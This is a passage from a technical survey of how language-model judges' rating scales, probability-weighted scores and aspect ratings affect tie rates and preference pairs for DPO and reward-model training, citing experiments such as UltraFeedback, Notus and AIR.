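or about 36 percent. Level 4 alone accounts for 25 of the 36 points. If the judge used all five levels equally often, the rate would be 20 percent. Dividing 1 by the tie rate gives the number of equally used levels that would produce the same rate, which here is 2.8. In this sense, the five-level scale works like one with fewer than three.

Responses to the same prompt tie more often than this, because part of the spread in a dataset comes from differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 10, 70 and 20 percent of responses at levels 3, 4 and 5. The other half are hard, with 4, 16, 50 and 30 percent at levels 1 to 4. The shares across the whole dataset are the same as before, but two responses to an easy prompt tie 54 percent of the time and two responses to a hard one 37 percent, for an average of about 45 percent.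 In general, the average tie rate within prompts exceeds the rate for the whole dataset by the sum of the variances of the $p_j$ across prompts. Sampling all candidates from one policy raises the tie rate within prompts further if the candidates tend to give much the same answer.

With only two candidates, a tie means the prompt yields no pair. With four, a complete tie is rarer, but partial ties are common. Under the original shares of 2, 8, 30, 50 and 10 percent, all four candidates tie on 7 percent of prompts. Two or more share the top score on 58 percent of prompts, and two or more share the bottom score on 43 percent.

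When responses tie, an arbitrary rule must pick the chosen or rejected one. A random pick does little harm if the tied responses are equally good, but it adds noise if the scale is too coarse to show a difference between them. Taking the first response in the list is riskier. If the same model's responses always come first, for example, the rule favors that model throughout the dataset. Fractional scores computed from the judge's probabilities avoid most ties.

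### More levels

Adding levels to the rating scale reduces ties, but the judge may not be able to tell the new levels apart. The experiment by Girrbach and colleagues shows both effects. They measured how often each judge's scores agreed with GPT-4's preference between the two responses. The results below are averages over the 12 judges.

| Outcome | Scale of 1 to 5 | Scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
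| Preferred response scores higher | 34% | 43% |
| Tie | 53% | 36% |
| Preferred response scores lower | 13% | 21% |

The longer scale reduced ties by about 18 percentage points. On balance, a little over 9 of those points became correct orderings and a little over 8 became wrong ones, which is barely better than chance. A developer who drops ties would get 64 pairs per 100 prompts instead of 47, but the share labeled correctly would fall from 72 to 67 percent.

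Results varied widely between the judges behind this average. With Llama 3 70B, correct orderings rose by 11 points and wrong ones by 4, so the extra levels captured real differences between responses. With InternLM2.5 20B, correct orderings rose by 17 points and wrong ones by 18.

Random variation in the ratings helps explain this. When Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate the same response ten times, the steadiest judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least steady did so about half the time or less. If a judge's ratings vary by a whole level from one run to the next, dividing the scale into finer levels adds little information. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be steadier.

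*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a result more favorable to long scales. As the rating scale grew from 5 levels to 10 and then 100, judges' scores conflicted less and less often with the same judges' direct comparisons. But tied scores counted as a conflict whenever the comparison had a winner. The conflict rate would fall even if the extra levels broke ties at random, so it makes long scales look better than they are.

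### Range

The range of a rating scale can affect how closely human and model scores agree, even when raters can make equally fine distinctions on every scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and allowed fractions on all three. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items from six benchmarks. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, where 1 is perfect agreement.

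These results don't show that 0–5 is the best scale for preference data. The scales ranked differently on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, where the intraclass correlation was 0.570 for 0–10, 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these differences are uncertain. The intraclass correlation is also lower when a judge is uniformly stricter than people, even though that wouldn't affect the order of its scores.

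Li and colleagues also measured the agreement between each judge's scores on the three scales, after converting all scores to a common range. Average agreement was about 0.95 for toxicity ratings but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.48 for the much smaller Mistral-7B. The choice of scale therefore seems to matter most for weak judges and open-ended questions.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

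The October 2026 study by Jo and colleagues is the most systematic test of scale design. It covers 16 scales, which vary in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), the number format (whole numbers or decimals) and whether the range is signed or unsigned. A signed range, such as −2 to 2, is centered on zero, and the unsigned equivalent is 1 to 5. Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, used every scale to rate 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 movie reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

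To compare the scales, Jo and colleagues converted each raw score $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ into

$$z = \frac{r-a}{b-a},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Both a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 and a 1 on a scale of −2 to 2 become 0.75. They also divided the converted range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted how many texts changed category when one feature of the scale changed.

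| Feature changed | Average movement of the converted score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding explains some of this movement. A three-point scale with whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion. If a judge's decimal scores were spread evenly, rounding them to these values would move them by 0.125 on average. The measured change between decimals and whole numbers on three-point scales was 0.146. On 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.013, but scores still moved by 0.078, so most of that movement must have another cause.

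The effect was largest for toxicity, where 29 to 40 percent of texts changed category, compared with 13 to 15 percent for political leaning and 8 to 10 percent for sentiment. A rubric that split the quality being rated into several dimensions, with evidence for low, middle and high scores on each, made almost no difference to these rates. When the three open models reasoned more, the average movement fell by only 0.006 to 0.016.

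Toxicity scores were especially sensitive to whether the scale included negative numbers. When decimals were allowed, the models put 47 to 52 percent of comments in the high-toxicity category on signed scales, but only 12 to 22 percent on unsigned ones. Jo and colleagues think the models treated 0 as "not toxic", even though the prompt assigned that label to the lowest score. They recommend unsigned scales for any quality that runs from absent to strong. In an older survey experiment they cite, people made a similar mistake, using the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to 5 than when they ran from 0 to 10.

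A judge that takes 0 to mean "harmless" will not use most of the negative levels. On a scale from −3 to 3, it then uses about four levels instead of seven, which raises the tie rate.

### Scales, prompts and models compared

A separate study, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026), found the same problem with signed scales. Ten models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, using four scales and three prompts of increasing detail, which makes 120 judge designs for each task. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The table gives the results for each scale, converted to points on the 1–7 scale. Bias is the size of a design's average over- or under-rating, and error is the average distance between its score for a sentence and the human score.

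| Scale | Sentiment bias | Sentiment error | Toxicity bias | Toxicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The two finer scales had smaller errors, but again some of the advantage is arithmetic. The human scores are averages and usually contain fractions, so a judge limited to seven whole numbers can't match them exactly.

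Apart from the signed scale (−3 to 3), the range of the rating scale made little difference to a toxicity judge's bias. Changing only the scale moved the bias by 0.19 points on average and by up to 0.93. Excluding the signed scale, the average was 0.07 and the maximum 0.29. Changing the model moved the bias by 0.15 on average, as did changing the prompt.

The scale also affected which models looked like good judges. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten models on the two seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. A developer who compares judges on one scale and then uses a different scale may pick the wrong judge.

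Neither October study trained a model on the scores. The items were separate sentences, reviews and comments rather than competing responses to one prompt, so the results don't show how many preference pairs would change. The over-rating of toxicity on signed scales looks largely like a shift in the scores, which would affect thresholds more than the order within pairs. For sentiment, the models ranked the texts much as humans did on all 16 scales that Jo and colleagues tested, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.95. The three-point scales with whole numbers had the lowest correlations, 0.87 to 0.90, as one would expect when fewer levels are available to separate the texts.

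### Describing the levels

A developer can describe only the ends of the scale or explain what every level means. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the shortest prompt briefly labeled a few levels, while the longest described each one. Average bias on toxicity fell from 0.21 with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest, and average error fell from 0.68 to 0.50. The longest prompt also removed most of the problem with the signed scale. Prompt detail made little difference on sentiment, where the judges already did well.

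The longest prompt also contained more examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the descriptions may not account for all of the improvement. In the AIR experiment, describing the score ranges in a pairwise prompt didn't improve the trained model.

### Adding up points

On an additive scale, the judge awards a point for each criterion that a response meets, and the total is the score. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses a five-point prompt of this kind. Criteria can also count against a response. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes a judge that answers yes or no to three desired and three undesired criteria, then subtracts the number of undesired criteria met from the number of desired criteria met. The judge rates each response three times, and the final score is the median. The researchers used this score to evaluate trained models, not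 to make preference pairs.

An additive score is easier to interpret because each point corresponds to a stated criterion, but very different responses can have the same total. With three yes-or-no criteria that each add a point and three that each subtract one, the answers can combine in 64 ways, but the total has only seven possible values, from −3 to 3. Twenty of those combinations total 0, including meeting none of the criteria and meeting all six.

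The difficulty of the criteria determines where the scores cluster. If a response has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of five criteria independently, 74 percent of responses score 4 or 5 and the tie rate is 32 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, scores center on 2 and 3 and the tie rate falls to 25 percent. Criteria that nearly all or nearly no responses meet add levels to the scale without separating the candidates.

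### Training on scores from different scales

Two studies compared models trained on finer and coarser scores, and in both, the models trained on finer scores did somewhat better. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected human ratings of chatbot responses on five levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They made two coarser versions of the toxicity ratings. One merged the five levels into three, and the other kept only "agree" and "disagree" and dropped the neutral ratings. They used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version.

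GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses. Compared with no preference tuning, the five-level ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, the three-level ratings by 0.225 and the two-level ratings by 0.198. This is direct evidence that merging levels can make preference tuning less effective at reducing toxicity. However, the two-level version also had less data because it lacked the neutral ratings. Every participant rated on five levels, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a shorter scale.

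Wang and colleagues tested scores from an AI judge. Various models answered 5,000 questions, and the judge's scores determined the preference pairs for DPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3.1-8B, raw | Qwen2.5-7B, length-controlled | Qwen2.5-7B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 8.0% | 11.9% | 8.1% |
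| DPO with 5-point scores | 19.1% | 20.9% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| DPO with 100-point scores | 20.5% | 24.2% | 18.5% | 18.8% |

The 100-point scores improved the length-controlled win rate by 1.4 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. The raw gains were about twice as large, which suggests that longer answers account for part of them. The 100-point method also computed the score differently. It averaged all the levels, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of taking the single number the judge wrote. This averaging breaks ties even on a five-point scale, so the extra levels may have contributed little to the gain. To isolate the effect of the scale, one judge would have to rate the same responses on both scales, with the score computed the same way, and a separate model would have to be trained on each set of pairs.

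## Turning the judge's probabilities into a score

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A judge about to write a score therefore assigns a probability to each possible score, though it writes only one. If it writes "4", the probability of "4" may have been close to 1, or "5" may have been almost as likely.

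### From probabilities to one number

Let $p_k$ be the probability of score $k$. Greedy decoding takes the most likely score, which statisticians call the mode. A second method has the judge score the same response several times, picking at random according to the probabilities, and averages the results. A third calculates the probability-weighted mean directly:

$$s = \sum_k k\,p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

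Here $\ell_k$ is the logit of score $k$, the raw number the model computes for that token. The second formula, called a softmax, turns the logits of the possible scores alone into probabilities that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues point out in the TrustJudge study that without this step, tokens that aren't scores can distort the result. If 10 percent of the probability went to such tokens, a mean of 4.45 would come out at about 4.0.

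The table shows four responses with invented probabilities on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Response | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 3.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 5 | 4.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |

Greedy decoding gives A and B the same score, although their means differ by 0.85. The two methods can also produce different winners. C has a higher most likely score than D but a lower mean, because the judge gave C a substantial chance of a 3.

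The average of several samples is a noisy estimate of the weighted mean. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by the square root of the number of samples. For A, that is about 0.5 for one sample and 0.22 for the average of five. Five samples are plenty to separate A from B, but not responses with close means. Suppose the judge gives one response a 5 with probability 0.20 and another a 5 with probability 0.17, and otherwise gives each a 4. Their means are 4.20 and 4.17. With five samples each, the first has the higher average 38 percent of the time, the second has it 29 percent of the time, and they tie 33 percent of the time.

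### Why means rank responses more accurately

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the most likely score with the weighted mean for four judges. It uses RewardBench and pairs from MT-Bench on which all human raters agreed, and counts a tie as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across judges, prompts and task categories. The table gives preference accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scores each response on its own from 1 to 9.

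| Judge | Most likely score | Weighted mean | Most likely score, after reasoning | Weighted mean, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Ties explain most of the difference between the mean and the most likely score. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 percent of pairs and Llama's on 35 percent. On those pairs, the mean was higher for the better response 72 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama. Breaking the ties with the mean would add about 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, close to the actual gains of 4.0 and 7.1 from using the mean on every pair. When the most likely scores differed, they were about as accurate as the means.

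A longer scale didn't help greedy decoding. With 99 levels instead of 9, GPT-4o's tie rate rose to 20 percent and its accuracy fell to 81.7 percent. Llama's tie rate fell to 24 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed. Rounding the weighted means to whole numbers on the 99-level scale gave an accuracy of 86.5 percent for GPT-4o and 78.5 percent for Llama, less than a percentage point below the unrounded means. A developer who wants whole-number scores can therefore keep most of the benefit by averaging before rounding.

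Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried subtracting a penalty from the mean when the judge gave substantial probability to low scores. This improved RewardBench accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. They didn't train any models on the scores, and all four judges date from 2024.

TrustJudge combined weighted means with a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced the rate of conflicts between scores and direct comparisons from 23.3 to 14.9 percent. As with longer scales, part of that improvement comes from having fewer ties.

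### What reasoning does to the probabilities

Asking the judge to write an explanation before scoring makes the weighted mean less useful. For GPT-4o, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this reduced the standard deviation of the scores from about 0.8 points to about 0.3 on the nine-point scale. Once the judge has written an explanation, usually only one score fits it. A different explanation might have led to a different score, but the final probabilities no longer reflect that uncertainty.

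Dropping the explanation raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges for the weighted mean and 1.4 for the most likely score. The study used only one reasoning prompt for each type of judgment. It also didn't test averaging over several explanations, which might recover some of the lost information but would use many more tokens.

Melikidze and colleagues saw the same effect in a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which rated both responses in each pair on four qualities. When it reasoned before scoring, it put nearly all the probability on a single digit in all eight ratings for 88.4 percent of pairs. Scoring without reasoning was also about 15 times as fast, at roughly 12,000 samples an hour instead of 800.

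### The ActiveUltraFeedback comparison

The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback had to answer with a single digit from 1 to 5. Melikidze and colleagues applied the softmax to the logits of the five digits, used the resulting probabilities to compute a weighted mean of the digits for each of four qualities, and averaged the four means. They chose this method after testing four configurations on 60,829 pairs in which one response was already marked as preferred. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

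| Configuration | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Correct when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 76.7% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Written digit | 75.4% | 14.7% | 88.3% |
| Weighted mean, after reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% | 82.9% |
| Written digit, after reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% | 83.5% |

The weighted mean has the highest win rate only because a tie counts as a failure. If a tie counted as half right, the written digit would score 82.7 percent and the weighted mean 76.7. Switching from the written digit to the mean removed all the ties, but it raised correct orderings by only 1.3 points and wrong ones by 13.4. Breaking the written digit's ties at random would have done better. The mean must therefore have broken ties worse than chance or reversed pairs that the written digits had ordered correctly, and the win rates don't show which.

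The mean also did better on two other tests. On RewardBench 2, it scored 0.744, compared with 0.698 for the digit with the highest logit. On AlpacaEval data, it agreed with human preferences 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for that digit. Together with the findings of Wang, Zhang and Choi, these results make it likely that means usually rank responses more accurately, but the pair test is a clear exception.

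### Probabilities in comparisons

A judge that compares two responses assigns a probability to each verdict. Suppose it prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first, but 0.4 when B comes first. The two verdicts contradict each other, so a developer who looks only at the verdicts would record a tie. Adding the probabilities from both orders gives A 1.3 and B 0.7, so A wins.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that combining the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a verdict raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 percent when ties were allowed. Judging a pair in both orders can thus provide more information than the verdicts alone, if the judge is more confident in one order than in the other.

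### Soft-Likert rewards

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used weighted means to train a model with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. This method uses the size of each score, so a small difference between two responses can affect training without the developer having to pair them.

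Their "soft-Likert" reward combines two judges, each of which rates a response from 1 to 5 against a rubric. (A Likert scale is a rating scale with ordered levels.) For judge $j$, let $E_j$ be the weighted mean and $V_j$ the variance of its rating probabilities. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}.$$

A judge that is certain of its rating gets a weight of 1, and a less certain judge gets a lower weight. If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 5, the second judge has a mean rating of 3.5 and a weight of about 0.31. The combined rating is 3.88, compared with 3.75 for a plain average. The method needs judges whose providers return token probabilities, which ruled out Gemini.

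When the judges strongly disagreed on a response, Liu, Harrington and colleagues also cancelled its effect by giving it the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. With this rule, replacing whole-number ratings with soft-Likert rewards raised the trained model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, from 0.295 to 0.364. Without it, soft-Likert rewards gave 0.330, slightly below the 0.339 from the best single judge.

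The improvement of 0.069 can't be credited to the weighted mean alone, because the whole-number version also used a different scale, with 10 points, and gave both judges equal weight. The weighting can have a large effect. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, weighting each judge by the probability of its top rating instead of by the variance lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266.

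### Greedy scores trained better models in AIR

The AIR study by He and colleagues tested all three methods in preference tuning, with pointwise scores from 0 to 9. The model trained on scores from greedy decoding beat the one trained on the average of five samples by 1.9 points and the one trained on weighted means by 1.4.

The difference is probably larger than the normal variation between training runs. When Melikidze et al. trained the same starting model on one dataset with five random seeds, the average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Their benchmarks and training settings were different, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the half-point difference between sampling and weighted means could easily be chance. He et al. didn't repeat their experiment with their second judge or second set of instructions.

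They suggest that greedy decoding avoids the noise of random sampling and "tokenization artifacts", but neither suggestion explains the 1.4 points well. Noise could explain why the five-sample average did badly, but the weighted mean involves no sampling. Tokenization can be a problem when a score such as 87 takes more than one token, but every score from 0 to 9 is a single digit.

### Ties as a filter

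A better explanation may be that greedy scores keep pairs of near-equal responses out of the training data. If two responses both get a 7, neither wins, so the natural choice is to drop the pair. With weighted means, the same responses might score 7.02 and 6.97. One then wins, and standard DPO gives the pair as much weight as one with scores of 9 and 3.

The accuracy results of Wang, Zhang and Choi fit this explanation. From 100 RewardBench pairs, GPT-4o's greedy scores would give 83 training pairs, with about 91 percent labeled correctly. The weighted mean would add 17 pairs, with only 72 percent correct. For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy scores would give 65 pairs with about 84 percent correct, and the mean would add 35 with 69 percent correct. On an accuracy benchmark, the extra pairs raise the score because their labels are correct more often than chance. In a training set of fixed size, they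 replace pairs with more reliable labels.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests how near-ties affect DPO. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a near-tied pair, with the higher-scoring one labeled as the winner. Models trained on both kinds of pair translated worse than models trained on clear pairs alone, despite having twice as much data. Near-ties also hurt performance in a summarization task.

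The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If raters truly prefer the chosen response with probability $\gamma$, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.5, the last factor is 1, so the policy should keep the reference model's ratio. Near-ties therefore keep the policy close to the reference model. Chen and colleagues observed this effect in both tasks.

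The filter explanation works best when any two responses can form a pair. If the developer pairs the best of several candidates with the worst, the gap is usually large under either method, and the weighted mean mainly decides between candidates that tie for first or last place. No experiment has tested whether the mean does harm there, but it could if the judge slightly but consistently favors long answers, because the mean, unlike random tie-breaking, would pass that preference on to the policy.

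In TrustJudge, by contrast, models trained on weighted means from a 100-point scale did better than models trained on ordinary five-point scores. Five levels produce more ties than AIR's ten, so greedy scores may have discarded or randomized more useful distinctions in TrustJudge. But the two studies also used different judges, responses and benchmarks.

A minimum score gap makes the choice of method less important, because it removes close pairs whichever method produced the scores. But the size of the gap has to suit the method. In the safety data for the LLM-jp-4 models, Liu and colleagues required a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1 on a five-point scale. That gap excludes only ties when scores are whole numbers, but with weighted means it would also exclude the pair A and B from the first table, whose scores differ by 0.85.

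### An experiment that would decide

A developer could test the filter explanation with a single round of judging, because the greedy score and the weighted mean can both be computed from the same probabilities. Only the training set would change, while the prompts, responses, number of pairs and training settings would stay the same.

| Training set | Score that picks the winner | Pairs allowed |
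|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Most likely score | Most likely scores differ |
| Full mean | Weighted mean | All |
| Filtered mean | Weighted mean | Most likely scores differ |
| Mean with a minimum gap | Weighted mean | Means differ by more than a set amount |

If ties act as a useful filter, the filtered mean should match the greedy set and outperform the full mean. If the filtered mean still does worse than the greedy set, the weighted mean must be a worse way to choose winners, because both sets allow the same pairs.

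Requiring a minimum gap between scores would show whether deliberately filtering out close pairs works better than the accidental filtering that rounding causes. Wang and colleagues included such a tolerance in TrustJudge, which counts two responses as tied if their scores differ by no more than a chosen amount. The comparison would be fair if the tolerance excluded the same share of pairs as ties in the greedy scores do. Because the effects are only 1 or 2 points, each training set would need several runs. A second judge would show whether the result depends on how one model spreads its probabilities.

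## Rating fixed qualities and combining the ratings

An overall rating depends on how much weight the judge gives to qualities such as accuracy, usefulness and obedience to the prompt. Many developers instead have the judge rate each response separately on a fixed list of qualities, then use a formula to combine these aspect ratings into one score. This gives the developer control over the trade-offs, though each quality's actual effect on the score can differ from what the developer intended.

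### UltraFeedback's two kinds of score

The best-known design comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset released in 2023. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction. GPT-4 then scored the responses in two ways.

For the aspect ratings, GPT-4 received all four responses in one prompt and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means that a response expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge, so a wrong answer that expresses doubt can still rate fairly high on honesty. The prompt described every level, such as 1 for an irrelevant response and 5 for one that met all the requirements in instruction following. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for each rating.

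To produce the overall score, GPT-4 read one response at a time, wrote a critique in the role of a teacher, and then gave a score from 1 to 10. The prompt listed the same four qualities to consider but did not specify how to weigh them.

The two kinds of score can produce different winners. Suppose a user asks, "Which novels about the sea from before 1900 should I read?" The ratings below are invented.

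| Response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Aspect mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four lively recommendations, one of them a 1952 novel presented as Victorian | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 9 |
| B: "Moby-Dick" and nothing else | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.25 | 6 |
| C: three correct titles with bland descriptions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 8 |
| D: a list of fish recipes | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.50 | 1 |

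B has the highest mean because three of the four aspects penalize mistakes, and its two-word answer contains none. A has the highest overall score because the judge gave its strengths a lot of weight and either missed the wrong date or didn't count it heavily. DPO would teach the policy to write brief, safe answers if the mean decides which response is preferred, and fuller but error-prone answers if the overall score does.

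### Reward models trained on each score

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the aspect means and another on the overall scores. They also trained both models on the same three public preference datasets. The table gives each model's preference accuracy on four sets of human comparisons.

| Training scores | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI Summarization | Stanford SHP | Average |
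|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect means | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Overall scores | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |

Most of the difference comes from WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions. WebGPT is also the most informative of the four tests, because it is the only one without related examples in the training data. On the other three, both models could learn from human labels of the same kind, so the source of the GPT-4 scores mattered less.

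Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the WebGPT result. Separate ratings may be more precise than one overall number, or GPT-4 may have applied a more consistent standard because it saw the four responses together. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the two kinds of score differed in both respects. The scores also differed in scale and in what GPT-4 wrote before giving them.

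*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) later compared many preference datasets by training models on them, and also found that UltraFeedback's aspect ratings worked better than its overall scores. Both studies used GPT-4 labels from 2023, and a current judge may give better overall scores.

### The faulty scores and Notus

Some of the overall scores in the released dataset were wrong. Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, sorted the data by the chosen response's score and found responses with the highest possible score, 10, but a scathing critique. It first identified hundreds of such cases and later put the number at about 2,000. The Hugging Face user dvilasuero edited the model card for Notus, Argilla's chat model, to add that most of the faulty scores were 10s.

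An error of this kind does more damage than its frequency suggests. If the judge mistakenly gives a 10 to a response it assessed as terrible, that response nearly always becomes the chosen one, and training raises its probability.

Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the mean of the four aspect ratings, which changed the chosen response in about half of all cases. For comparison, two unrelated ways of picking the best of four responses would disagree 75 percent of the time. The faulty scores can explain only a small part of the changes, because 2,000 of them would affect about 3 percent of the dataset even if each belonged to a different prompt. Most of the changes must come from ties and from disagreement between the two kinds of score.

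Argilla then trained Notus on the rebuilt pairs. It otherwise followed the recipe for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Hugging Face had trained using the overall scores.

| Benchmark | Zephyr (overall scores) | Notus (aspect means) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, original version | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |

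These results are close to a draw. Each AlpacaEval win rate has a typical random error of about 1 percentage point, which is more than the difference between the models. One of the academic benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is also compromised, because UltraFeedback contains some of its questions. Excluding TruthfulQA increases Notus's lead on the academic benchmarks from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

Replacing half of the chosen responses changed little, likely in part because both scores usually pick a good response and both models learned from pairs of the best response and a random other one. Argilla did not determine which score would work better once the faulty scores were corrected.

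Melikidze and colleagues still average the aspect ratings, although their judge rates each response separately. Argilla's documentation for distilabel, its library for building datasets, also includes an example of a cheaper option, in which GPT-4 gives a single overall rating.

### Rules for combining the ratings

An equal mean is one case of a weighted sum,

$$s(y) = \sum_a w_a\, r_a(y),$$

where $r_a(y)$ is the rating of response $y$ on aspect $a$, and the weights $w_a$ add up to 1. In a weighted sum, a high rating on one aspect can make up for a low one on another. Other rules limit this. A minimum uses only the lowest rating, and a veto excludes any response that falls below a threshold on a critical aspect. The table applies these rules to the four responses about sea novels.

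| Rule | Winner | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mean | B (4.25) | Few faults on most aspects |
| Half the weight on helpfulness, the rest shared equally | A (4.17) | Being useful, even with errors |
| Minimum | C (4) | Having no serious weakness |
| Truthfulness of at least 3, then the helpfulness-weighted sum | C (4.00) | Being useful without serious errors |

The minimum depends only on the lowest-rated aspect, so a response with ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 2 gets the same score as one with four 2s. It also produces more ties than the mean, since the minimum of four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 has only five possible values, while their mean has 17. Suppose the ratings are independent, and each has a 2 percent chance of being 1, 8 percent of being 2, 30 percent of being 3, 50 percent of being 4 and 10 percent of being 5. Two responses then tie 37 percent of the time under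 the minimum and 17 percent under the mean. Real aspect ratings tend to rise and fall together, which makes ties under the mean more common than 17 percent.

A veto depends heavily on the accuracy of a single rating. If the judge wrongly gives a correct response a 2 for truthfulness, the response is excluded however high its other ratings are. The developer must also decide whether an excluded response may still serve as the rejected response in a pair. Pairing C with A would teach the policy to avoid false dates, while dropping A would leave only B and D to contrast with C.

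### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

An aspect affects the order of the candidates only if its ratings differ between them. If all four responses to a prompt get a 4 for honesty, honesty has no influence, whatever its weight. One way to measure an aspect's influence is its share of the variance of the combined score among the candidates:

$$\text{share}_a = \frac{w_a \operatorname{Cov}(r_a, s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}.$$

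The aspects' shares of influence on the combined rating add up to 1. Suppose four unrelated aspects have equal weights, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 on three of them but only 0.25 on the fourth. The fourth aspect then has about 2 percent of the influence, even though it has a quarter of the weight.

A developer can correct this by dividing each aspect's ratings by their standard deviation across the dataset. This helps if the judge detects real differences but uses a narrow range of ratings. If the differences are mostly noise, it only magnifies the noise. Standardizing within each prompt is riskier because a trivial difference between nearly identical responses would count as much as a large difference between responses to another prompt.

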